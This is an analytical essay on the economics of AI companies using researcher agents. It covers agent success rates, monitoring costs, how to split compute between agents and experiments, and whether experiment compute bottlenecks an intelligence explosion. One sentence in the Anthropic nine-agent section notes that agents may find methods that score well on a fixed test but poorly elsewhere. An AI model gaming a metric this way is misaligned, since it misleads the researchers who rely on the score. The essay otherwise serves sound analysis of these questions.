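Nobody has a good measurement of λ for researcher agents. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* contrasts the assumptions in takeoff models with the few experiments on large groups of agents. In an illustrative model by Eth and Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, so λ is 1. A 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others assumes a more than proportional gain, with software improving about 2.6 times as fast when effective research labour doubles.

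Naam finds much weaker returns in the experiments. More agents get through a list of separate problems faster, but on a single hard problem the gain from each extra agent often shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He admits that the data are limited. He also notes that OpenAI increased its token use per researcher 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. This exponent isn't a measurement of λ, because experiments need their own chips and many of the tokens were used for work other than starting experiments.

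In a small study by researchers at NTT Research and Harvard, groups of agents had to agree on the identity of a national flag when each agent could see only a piece of it. Groups of sixteen did best, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report. Smaller groups collected too little evidence to agree, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guess. This task is very different from research, where agents can work on separate questions without having to agree.

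The penalty may also shrink as agents learn to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to exchange messages. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. Naam responds that the number of agents doesn't show how much the last thousand contributed. To measure that, OpenAI would have to repeat the run with fewer agents.

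Running each copy faster avoids duplication, but it wastes chip capacity. An agent runs faster when it shares the chips with fewer others, but the chips then produce fewer tokens each time they read the parameters. In Epoch AI's formula for the GB200 rack, cutting the batch from 870 conversations to 100 makes each one about 40% faster and reduces the rack's total output by more than 80%. Generating tokens faster also doesn't shorten experiments. The Dublin agent generated no tokens for about 90% of its ten weeks, so generating them ten times as fast would have let it finish only about 9% sooner.

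The third option is to let the agent write more tokens before it acts. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed how much this can help on hard problems. But Naam observes that many curves of test scores against thinking time are roughly logarithmic, so each further gain of, say, five points might take ten times as much compute as the last. Longer thinking also raises the tokens per human hour in the chain, so the same chips supply fewer human-equivalents. Longer thinking can still be the best use of compute if it lets an agent finish a task that no number of quick attempts would complete.

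### How often the agents succeed

These calculations assume that a human-equivalent finishes its task, but OpenAI's agents often do not. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

The rates vary even more by type of work. All the rates below are OpenAI's estimates. Those for monitoring runs, launching runs and inference code come from its own report, those for technical questions and building environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the other three come from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*.

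| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents do best at monitoring and technical help, two of the areas in which OpenAI's token use had grown fastest by August. Researchers seem to be sending them the work they are good at, which makes the rise in their success rate since March hard to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks people delegate. The rate would rise with no change in the agents if researchers stopped giving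 them jobs they always failed, and it would understate progress if researchers gave them harder jobs as they improved.

The poor result for inference code matters for the feedback loop because better inference code is one of the quickest ways to run more agents on the same chips.

### Failed attempts, review and monitoring

With a 46% success rate, a company needs on average 2.2 attempts for each finished task, and with 25% it needs four. This assumes that each attempt is a fresh draw. An agent that cannot do a task will fail again however often it tries, and then a person has to step in. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September data needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. (Fortune (2026) describes the four to eight hours as the agents' working time, but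 Help Net Security takes them as the time a person would need, which matches how OpenAI groups tasks elsewhere.)

Someone also has to identify failed attempts. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that need a lot of human correction, and some OpenAI researchers told the company that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up. An undetected mistake can waste a large training run, which costs far more than the agent's tokens.

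Checking agents takes compute as well as people. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian news report, OpenAI has said that using other models to monitor agents can take about 20% as much inference compute as the agents themselves use. Irtafax mentions this alongside OpenAI's stricter controls on its riskiest workloads, so the figure may not apply to every agent. If it did, a company would need one monitoring chip for every five chips running agents. Monitoring would add about half a percentage point to an agent share of 2.6%, and a company with a fixed budget for both would get 17% less work from its agents.

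The cost of a usable result is then:

cost per result = (agent cost × 1.2 + cost of review) ÷ success rate

A three-hour task costs about $11 in tokens, at 360,000 tokens per human hour and $10 per million tokens. Suppose a researcher on $119 an hour, the salary that Jaffe and Sherburn assumed, spends half an hour reviewing each attempt. At a 46% success rate, a successful result costs about $160, of which review is about four-fifths. A researcher doing the task unaided costs $357. But if each attempt takes one agent-hour at $250, the list-price figure implied by OpenAI's data, a successful result costs about $780, more than the unaided researcher. At OpenAI's own chip costs, the figure would be between these two agent estimates.

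A company with billions to spend on chips may be limited more by its researchers' time than by money. In the same example, the researcher spends 1.1 hours on review for every three hours of usable work, so even if the agents were free, one researcher could get through only about 2.8 times as much work of this kind. To do better, the company needs agents that fail less often or results that people can check faster. Extra chips help with either only if the agents use them to check their own work.

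### Nine agents on one problem

Review takes almost no effort when a computer can score the result. Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind in April 2026. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on a safety research problem, how to train a strong model using only the flawed answers of a weaker one. A method's score is the share of a performance gap that it closes, from 0% if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher to 100% if it does as well as it would when trained on correct answers.

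Two human researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap. The nine agents closed 97% after about 800 hours of combined work, or about 89 hours each. This cost $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour, including both the agents' tokens and the training runs they used to test their ideas. The figure excludes the cost of the staff who chose the problem, built the test and examined the results.

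The agents cost roughly twice as much as two human researchers, whose salaries would come to about $9,500 for 40 hours each at $119 an hour. The agents worked ten times as many hours, and Anthropic got a much better score for the extra money. An agent-hour cost less than a tenth of the $250 that OpenAI's data imply, even though the agents' figure included training runs. This gap is another reason to doubt that an agent-hour has a standard price, though small experiments and lighter sessions could explain much of it.

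The problem suited the agents unusually well. They got a score after each trial run, so they could see whether an idea had worked and try another without asking anyone, and a failed attempt used up only chip time. People had already decided that the question was worth asking and that this score was the right way to measure an answer. A fixed score also creates a risk that agents find methods that do well on the particular test and poorly elsewhere. Much of the work at an AI company has no such score. It may take months to learn whether a new training environment teaches a model the right thing, and OpenAI's agents complete just 29% of the work of building one unaided.

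The experiment also doesn't settle how much running nine agents in parallel helped, because λ depends on the slope of the curve and Anthropic's result gives only one point on it. A single agent working for 800 hours might have closed as much of the gap, but it would have taken more than a month, while the nine agents each ran for under four days.

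## How a company divides compute between agents and experiments

The $18,000 that Anthropic spent on its nine agents paid for both their tokens and the training runs they launched. For the same money, Anthropic could have run more agents with fewer training runs, or the reverse. A company makes this choice on a much larger scale when it divides its R&D compute. The best division depends on how much labour the agents supply per chip and how well extra labour can make up for running fewer experiments.

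### The research production function

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. A simple one for AI research is:

rate of software progress ∝ L^α × E^(1−α)

L = H + qA

A + E = C

L is research labour, E is experiment compute and A is agent compute. The company has H human researchers, and each unit of agent compute adds the equivalent of q more. C is the compute left to divide between agents and experiments after the company sets aside what it needs for final training runs and data generation. The labour exponent α is the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour rises by 1% and experiment compute stays fixed. This form is called a Cobb-Douglas function.

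Ryan Greenblatt proposes exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's Claude models. The exponents add up to 1 because he assumes that staff who worked X times as fast, with X times the experiment compute, would make progress X times as fast. This leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The 0.55 is his judgement, and he also calls 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible". If staff worked four times as fast with the same experiment compute, progress would be 1.5 times as fast with a labour exponent of 0.3, 2.1 times with 0.55 and 2.6 times with 0.7.

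Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so software progress has to become 2.5 times as fast for overall AI progress to double in speed. With his exponents, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. He understands that the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, would require them to work about 8 times as fast, which corresponds to an α of 0.44. Anthropic has suggested roughly 40 times, which corresponds to an α of 0.25. Greenblatt doubts Anthropic's figure, partly because the company has not explained what its measure of productivity means.

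Greenblatt trusts his exponents only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and they describe staff who work faster, not a larger staff. He considers extra staff much less useful than extra speed. Two people have to divide the work and may repeat each other's mistakes, whereas one person working twice as fast finishes every step sooner. Agents working in parallel are more like extra staff, so the formula L = H + qA overstates their value unless q already accounts for duplication.

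### The best split

Suppose the company takes one unit of compute from experiments and gives it to agents. The extra agents add q to labour, which raises the rate of progress by a fraction αq ÷ L. The lost experiments lower it by a fraction (1 − α) ÷ E. The company should keep moving chips to agents until the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

αq ÷ (H + qA) = (1 − α) ÷ (C − A)

Solving for A gives the best amount of agent compute:

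A = αC − (1 − α)H ÷ q

Without human researchers, the agents would get a share α of the compute. The second term reduces this share because people already supply some of the labour. The reduction is large when agents are weak and almost disappears when they are strong. For a company with 1,000 researchers, the formula gives these shares:

| If all the compute ran agents, they would equal | α = 0.3 | α = 0.55 | α = 0.7 |
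|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 2,000 people | 0% | 33% | 55% |
| 10,000 people | 23% | 50% | 67% |
| 100,000 people | 29% | 55% | 70% |

With α at 0.55, the company should run no agents if its compute could support fewer than about 820 human-equivalents. Above that, the share of compute used for agents rises quickly and then levels off at 55%, however good the agents become. Better agents make each chip that runs them more valuable, but they also make labour more plentiful, which makes experiments more valuable, and in a Cobb-Douglas function these two effects cancel exactly.

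The formula gives the best share but not how much the company gains by choosing it. In the 1,000-person case, moving 10% of compute to agents speeds up progress by only 0.5% compared with running none. In the 10,000-person case, the best split nearly doubles the rate of progress, but giving agents either a quarter or three-quarters of compute would still make progress about 1.75 times as fast as without them. A company's managers could therefore choose a share far from the best one without noticing much difference in the rate of progress.

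### Why OpenAI's agents use so much less than 55%

If OpenAI used half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for R&D, and one H100 could run one human-equivalent, its R&D compute could support 870,000 human-equivalents. The formula would then allocate 55% of that compute to agents, whereas the middle estimate for October 2026 was 2.6%. Final training runs and data generation explain only part of the gap, because even if they took half of R&D compute, agents would be using about 5% of the rest.

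For 2.6% to be the best share, OpenAI's compute would have to support only about 860 human-equivalents, or one per thousand H100s. That would make the agents almost useless, which is hard to reconcile with how heavily researchers use them.

The formula is probably wrong in several ways. At one human-equivalent per H100, running agents on 2.6% of R&D compute would increase labour 24-fold, and 3.3% would increase it 30-fold, the limit of Greenblatt's range. Nothing supports using his exponents for a share as high as 55%.

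Duplication between agents also lowers the best share of compute to give them. With a parallelisation penalty λ, that share levels off at αλ ÷ (αλ + 1 − α). If α is 0.55, this is 46% when λ is 0.7 and 33% when λ is 0.4. Both shares are still more than ten times the estimate for OpenAI, so duplication cannot be the main reason OpenAI's share is so low.

A more serious problem is that the formula adds agents to people as if they could do the same jobs. At present, agents need people to set their tasks and check their results. If a researcher needs half an hour to review each attempt at a three-hour task, 1,000 researchers who did nothing else could keep up with the output of 6,000 human-equivalents. These would use 0.7% of OpenAI's R&D compute at one H100 each, or 2.8% if long conversation histories meant each needed four. Any more agents would produce work that nobody had time to check. These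 shares are close to the estimate for OpenAI, but the review time and the number of chips per agent are both guesses.

OpenAI's use of agents has also probably not reached the level the company will settle on, since it was recently doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*).

### When labour can't easily replace experiments

A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that a company can always make up for fewer experiments with enough extra labour. This may be wrong. Researchers can plan an experiment more carefully, stop a failing one early or predict its result from a smaller one, but at some point they have to run it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. (In the estimate of OpenAI's spending, the same letter stood for a standard deviation.) A more general function lets it vary:

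rate ∝ [w × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here w is the weight on labour. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function. When σ is 1, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, with w in place of α. Greenblatt is unsure which form is right but leans towards Cobb-Douglas.

If agents do all the research labour, the best split is:

A ÷ E = (w ÷ (1 − w))^σ × q^(σ−1)

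Suppose a company initially splits its compute evenly between agents and experiments, and its agents then become four times as productive per chip. If σ is 0.5, the ratio of agent compute to experiment compute is multiplied by 4^(−0.5), or one half, so the agents' share falls from 50% to 33%. If σ is 2, the ratio is multiplied by four and the share rises to 80%. If σ is 1, the share stays at 50%.

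A low σ means that each experiment needs a roughly fixed amount of labour. Once agents can supply that labour with a quarter of the chips, the company moves most of the other three-quarters to experiments. With a high σ, the company can more easily substitute labour for experiments, so when labour requires fewer chips, it has reason to use more labour and run fewer experiments.

Better software can make experiments more productive too, and the best split depends only on agents' productivity relative to that of experiments. If researchers learn twice as much from each trial run while agents also become twice as productive, the split doesn't change. The capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew about 1.8 times as much as their arithmetic speed in the year to mid-2026. If arithmetic speed limits experiments, that relative gain alone would move an even split to 43% for agents with σ at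 0.5, and to 64% with σ at 2.

The next table includes 1,000 human researchers and sets w to 0.55. Labour is in units of 1,000 people, and compute is a fraction of C. The last row uses the rough figure for OpenAI.

| If all the compute ran agents, they would equal | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 10,000 people | 18% | 50% | 93% |
| 100,000 people | 9% | 55% | 99% |
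| 870,000 people | 3.5% | 55% | over 99% |

When σ is 0.5, the agents' share of compute rises to about 20% and then falls. It rises because the first agents relieve a shortage of labour. It falls once labour is plentiful and experiments are scarce.

A share of 2 or 3% is close to the best share for OpenAI if it has a great deal of agent labour and σ is 0.5, but it could also be the best share for a company whose agents are barely worth running, whatever the value of σ. As agents improve further, their share should fall in the first case and rise in the second, so the direction of change can distinguish the two.

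The estimated rise in OpenAI's share between August and October 2026 is not evidence for a high σ. The share rises in every column of the table while agents are starting to add to human labour, and it would also rise if OpenAI were slowly adjusting to a best split that had changed months earlier. Whether the share rises or falls is evidence about σ only when agents do nearly all the labour and the company has had time to adjust. Such evidence may become available in the next few years if companies publish the share.

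### AI 2027's forecast

Romeo Dean had to choose these shares for every year to the end of 2027 when he wrote the AI 2027 *Compute Forecast* in April 2025. He divided all of a leading company's compute, including what it uses for customers:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
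| Experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Researcher agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Agents as a share of agents and experiments | 20% | 40% | 30% | 15% |

The last row follows from two rows above it. Until 2026, agents' share of the compute used for agents and experiments rises as agents become useful. It then falls by more than half in two years, although Dean projects that agents will advance from ordinary assistants to superhuman coders and then to superintelligence. The number of chips running agents still grows, to about 1 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, because the company's total compute grows so quickly.

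Dean keeps the agents' share low because he expects labour to be abundant and experiment compute scarce. This reasoning assumes that σ is below 1. If σ is 1 or above, better agents are never a reason to lower their share.

The table allows a rough estimate of σ. During 2027 the ratio of agent compute to experiment compute falls from 0.43 to 0.17, a factor of 0.4. If agents became ten times as productive per chip relative to experiments over the year, then 10^(σ−1) = 0.4 and σ is about 0.6. If they became a hundred times as productive, σ is about 0.8. Dean doesn't give the productivity gain, but his figures for copies and speed imply that each chip produces only about 1.5 times as many tokens by the end of the year, so most of either gain would have to come from smarter agents.

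An estimate like this reflects Dean's assumptions and is not independent evidence about AI research. He calls his section on compute use "a best guess not an informed forecast". Part of the forecast is also hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.6. He has AI research speeding up from 4 times its normal pace in early 2027 to 2,000 times at the end of the year, while experiment compute grows only about fivefold. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, more labour cannot produce a jump that large, and the agents would have to learn far more from each experiment than people do.

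Spending data also cast doubt on his starting point, in which 40% of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to training runs and 4% to experiments. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the final training runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending that year. Training runs for unreleased models may explain some of the difference, but experiments almost certainly used more than 4%. Agents would then have had a smaller share of the compute used by agents and experiments together than the table shows.

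Dean's guess of 4% for agents looks somewhat high for 2026. The middle estimate for October is about 1.3% of OpenAI's total compute if half goes to customers, and the share was much lower earlier in the year.

### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

A company could also ask its researchers how they value agents against other resources. OpenAI's staff survey asked, in separate questions, how much team compute and how much headcount respondents would trade for three more months of coding agents. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 members of the research organisation took part.

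Together, the two answers imply a value for α. In the Cobb-Douglas function, losing 30% of compute multiplies the rate of progress by 0.7^(1−α). Losing 40% of the staff multiplies it by 0.6^α, if the amount of agent labour shrinks along with the team. Both sacrifices are supposed to be worth exactly as much as the agents, so the two losses should be equal:

0.7^(1−α) = 0.6^α

α = ln 0.7 ÷ (ln 0.7 + ln 0.6) ≈ 0.41

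At this value, either sacrifice slows the team by 19%, which means the agents make it about 23% faster. With Greenblatt's 0.55, the compute answer implies that the agents make the team 17% faster, while the headcount answer implies 32%.

The estimate of 0.41 is fragile. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and a small change in their answers matters. If the median for headcount had been 30%, α would be 0.50, and if it had been 50%, α would be 0.34. The two medians may also come from different people, so perhaps no single respondent holds the view that the two medians together imply. The result also depends on whether respondents counted their agents' own chip time as team compute. And the trade was hypothetical, as Infobae points out, so nobody had to work for three months with the smaller team they had chosen.

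Even if the survey answers were reliable, they would not contradict Greenblatt, because his exponent applies to faster work and the survey asked about fewer people. With his exponents and a λ of about 0.57, cutting staff by 40% slows research as much as cutting compute by 30%, which matches the survey.

The answers seem to suggest that OpenAI should run many more agents. If 600 people with agents do as much as 1,000 without, the agents do the work of 400 people. If they do that with 2.6% of the compute, all of the compute could run agents equivalent to about 15,000 people. The best share of compute for agents would then be 52% if σ is 1, and still about 17% if σ is 0.5.

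But the survey asked about keeping all the agents or losing all of them, so it measured the average value of an agent. The best split depends on the value of the last one added. A researcher's first agent might watch training runs overnight and fix bugs that would have ruined them, while the sixteenth may be writing code that waits three days for review. Researchers could be willing to give up 30% of their compute to keep the first agent but not 1% to add a seventeenth. To learn the value of extra agents, OpenAI would have to ask its staff what they would trade for 10% more of them, or give some teams 10% more and compare the results.

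### Competition from customers and training runs

The company also decides how large C should be. Chips that run agents or experiments could instead serve paying customers. Anthropic, which had more demand than it could meet, spent about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue. Each dollar of chip time it kept for research may therefore have cost it as much as $6.70 in sales.

For 1,000 researchers, OpenAI could have earned roughly $2.8 billion a year by selling its agents' inference at list price. It would have earned less if it had no customers waiting or had to offer discounts.

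Unmet customer demand is a reason to use less compute for research, but not to favour experiments over agents, because an hour on the same chip forgoes the same revenue whether agents or experiments use it. Once human labour no longer matters, a company that cuts its research compute, C, by a tenth to serve more customers should cut agents and experiments by about the same proportion. While people still supply much of the labour, it should cut agents by more, because fewer experiments need less labour and the people still supply as much as before.

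Dean expects companies to favour research over serving customers. In his forecast, customers' share of compute falls from 28% in 2026 to 13% in late 2027, partly because the company delays the release of its best models and uses them for its own research. The compute serving customers still rises from about 1.1 million H100-equivalents to 2 million, because total compute grows faster than the customers' share falls. The company also needs its revenue to keep growing to pay for the next set of chips.

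Agents and experiments compete with final training runs for compute, but they also depend on them. A better training method is worth nothing to customers, and little to the agents, until the company trains a model with it. If the company uses too much compute to find improvements, it will have too little left to train a new model with them. Dean solves this problem by assuming that the company does no large pre-training runs in 2027 and keeps improving its 2026 model with reinforcement learning, so that training runs need only 20% of compute by the end of the year.

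Not every chip can switch between these uses, which weakens the assumption that A + E = C. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, while a group of agents can run on a single rack in another building. Dean expects companies to build chips for running models, with twice the H100's ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic speed. If a company moved such chips from agents to experiments, the experiments would benefit less than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. Rollouts and evaluations, which are largely inference, could still use them well.

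Growth in total compute also eases the competition between agents and experiments for now. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling every year, which is about 20% growth every two months. Between mid-August and October, agents took an extra 1.7% of R&D compute under the middle assumptions, so much more was left for experiments than before. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, which OpenAI linked to both more use of agents and more available compute. If agent use continues to grow several times as fast as compute, it will begin to reduce the compute left for experiments.

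### Budgets that agents control

So far, people have made the decisions about compute, but Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Google DeepMind's Gemini models, said on the company's own podcast in November 2026 that agents now control part of its compute (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*). They choose which experiments to run for the next Gemini model, manage the budgets and carry out the work. *Deepmind*, a German news report on the same interview (Schock, 2026), adds that the agents evaluate the results, and that Kavukcuoglu thinks the company is still some way from AI that improves itself without people.

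Faisal notes that DeepMind has not disclosed how much compute its agents control. That figure would differ from agent compute, which is the compute used to run the agents themselves. If an agent controls 1,000 chips and uses 20 to run itself and 980 for trial training runs, agent compute is 20 chips. Another company's agents could run on 200 chips while people approve every experiment. DeepMind's agents may have more authority over experiments than OpenAI's, yet run on a smaller share of their company's chips.

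Giving an agent its own budget can still change the split. If the budget covers both tokens and experiments, the agent has to divide it between them, as the company would, and can decide in each case whether to think longer or run another test. An agent whose budget covers only experiments has no reason to save tokens. Jaffe and Sherburn used this second kind of budget in their test of research judgement, and total costs rose by about half when they made a model keep generating text during its experiments. A company that sets budgets this way could end up using far more compute on agents than it would have chosen.

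## Whether too little experiment compute holds the agents back

Suppose a company's agents propose ten times as many changes to a training method, but the company has no extra chips to test them. Some of the extra labour will go into choosing better experiments, and the rest will produce ideas that wait in a queue. If most of the labour goes into ideas that wait, adding agents speeds up research only a little, and takeoff speed depends mainly on how fast the company can get more chips.

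### The bottleneck argument

AI researchers can rarely tell from theory whether a change to a model will help, so they have to try it. Sholto Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini models, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2024 that researchers already have long lists of ideas, and that the hard part is deciding which to pursue when early results are unclear. Such a team gains little from agents that only suggest more ideas, but it could gain a lot from agents that are good at choosing among them.

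Testing an idea takes chip time, no matter how many people or agents prepared the run. Using small models saves most of that time, but their results often don't carry over to large ones. Douglas said that changes which help at small scale can hurt at larger scale, and that nobody knows in advance whether a trend will hold. A researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gave the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2. Companies therefore test promising ideas again on larger models, and these tests take more compute as the models they release get bigger.

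Because ideas get harder to find, each new improvement also takes more experiments than the last. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) includes this step in the sceptics' case, though he disputes their conclusion. If experiment compute stays fixed, progress can slow even after a company has made the best possible use of it.

Experiments take time as well as chips. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes.

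### How much labour can achieve on its own

The strength of the bottleneck depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. The table shows how much faster software progress becomes when labour grows and experiment compute stays fixed. The figures come from the CES production function with a weight of 0.55 on labour.

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
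|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 13 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.6 | 45 | 318 |
| Without limit | 1.1 | 2.2 | 6.4 | no limit | no limit |

Ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55) when σ is 1, but almost no faster when σ is close to 0. The table assumes that labour and experiments start roughly in balance. A company with idle chips would gain from extra labour even at a very low σ, but only until its agents' experiments were using all of those chips.

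If σ is below 1 and labour has weight w, progress can become at most (1 − w)^(σ/(σ−1)) times as fast, however many agents the company adds and however clever they are. Critics of fast-takeoff forecasts often take their σ from other industries. Epoch AI, for example, used an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Davidson, who gives labour and compute equal weight, calculates that a σ of 0.7 would limit software progress to about six times its present speed. He reports that estimates from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100 times the present speed.

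### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ from the records of AI companies. Their method relies on prices. When chip time gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. If compute can easily replace labour, it will use a great deal more, and if the two have to go together, the ratio will hardly change. In the baseline model:

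ln(experiment compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

The slope of this line is the estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu fitted the line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with a separate constant for each company. Most of the observations come from DeepMind and OpenAI.

The headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements where these existed and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company had probably used, adjusted for the chips' speed.

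They had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three. They chose that ratio because *The Information* had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

The baseline model gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). At that value, labour easily replaces experiment compute, so a company with plenty of agents could keep speeding up without more chips.

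Whitfill and Wu then changed their baseline model's assumption that a given amount of compute is equally useful for research in any year. Their frontier-experiments model instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at or near the size of its largest models. If those models become ten times as large, the same compute is enough for only a tenth as many experiments. This model gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

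An example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose that over several years wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, experiment compute per employee rises a hundredfold, and training runs become a thousand times as large. The baseline σ is then ln 100 ÷ ln 10, or 2, which suggests that the company replaced labour with compute as compute became cheaper. But each frontier experiment now costs a hundred times as much relative to a wage, and the company has cut the number of experiments per employee only tenfold. Measured this way, σ is ln 10 ÷ ln 100, or 0.5, which suggests that the company kept paying for expensive experiments because it couldn't do without them.

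Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay levels used to correct for other influences on wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

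The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the frontier-experiments model, but calculating compute prices another way lowers the baseline estimate of σ from 2.58, which implies no ceiling on progress, to 0.89, which implies a distant one. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out a σ below 1 either.

The assumption that experiment compute is always one third of training compute is a bigger problem. If the true ratio were constant but not one third, only the constant in the equation would change. But if companies moved compute between training and experiments during the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worst for the frontier-experiments model. With a fixed ratio, every company can run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so the data contain no variation in the input whose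 effect the model is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

Once the model controls for training compute, only headcount can still vary on the left side of the equation. The estimate near 0 therefore means that companies with the same training compute did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to chip prices. An AI company could have kept hiring for many reasons unrelated to experiments, such as building a sales force.

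Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. They argue that the baseline uses better data, but that if it were right, its estimate should have stayed about the same when they accounted for training compute. Instead, the estimate fell sharply. This test is weaker than it looks because they calculated experiment compute from training compute, so any error in the training figures affects both sides of the equation.

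### Later estimates and proposed trials

A year later, nobody seems to have produced a better estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the available evidence on each part of the feedback loop. On how well labour and experiment compute substitute for each other, they cite only Whitfill and Wu, two of their co-authors, and call the findings "inconclusive". They also say it is still unclear whether larger training runs require more experiment compute, the assumption on which the two models differ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model from October, leaves experiment compute to future research.

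Ho and Whitfill instead used compute's share of research spending as its exponent, because a company in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. They guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of spending on compute and researchers together, with a central value of 67%. The labour exponent α is then about 0.33, so ten times the labour makes progress only about 2.1 times as fast. This method assumes that σ is 1, so the result is not evidence about σ.

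A company could measure σ directly by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but consider it expensive. Varying the number of agents instead of people would cost less. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

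Three such answers would be enough for a rough test. Suppose a manager expects more researchers and more compute together to double progress. If σ is 1, the gains from each alone should also multiply to 2. If the manager expects each alone to speed up progress only 1.3 times, the product is about 1.7, which points to a σ below 1.

Ho and Whitfill would also test how well improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If most carry over, the case for the frontier-experiments model weakens. A full test requires a training run as large as the biggest commercial ones, so only a few companies could do it.

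The rapid growth in agent use could have provided some evidence without a trial, but outsiders cannot isolate its effect on software progress. OpenAI reported in July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If labour could easily substitute for experiments, software progress should have sped up noticeably. But OpenAI's total compute also grew over those months and its models improved, and it has not published a measure of its software progress that would let outsiders separate these effects.

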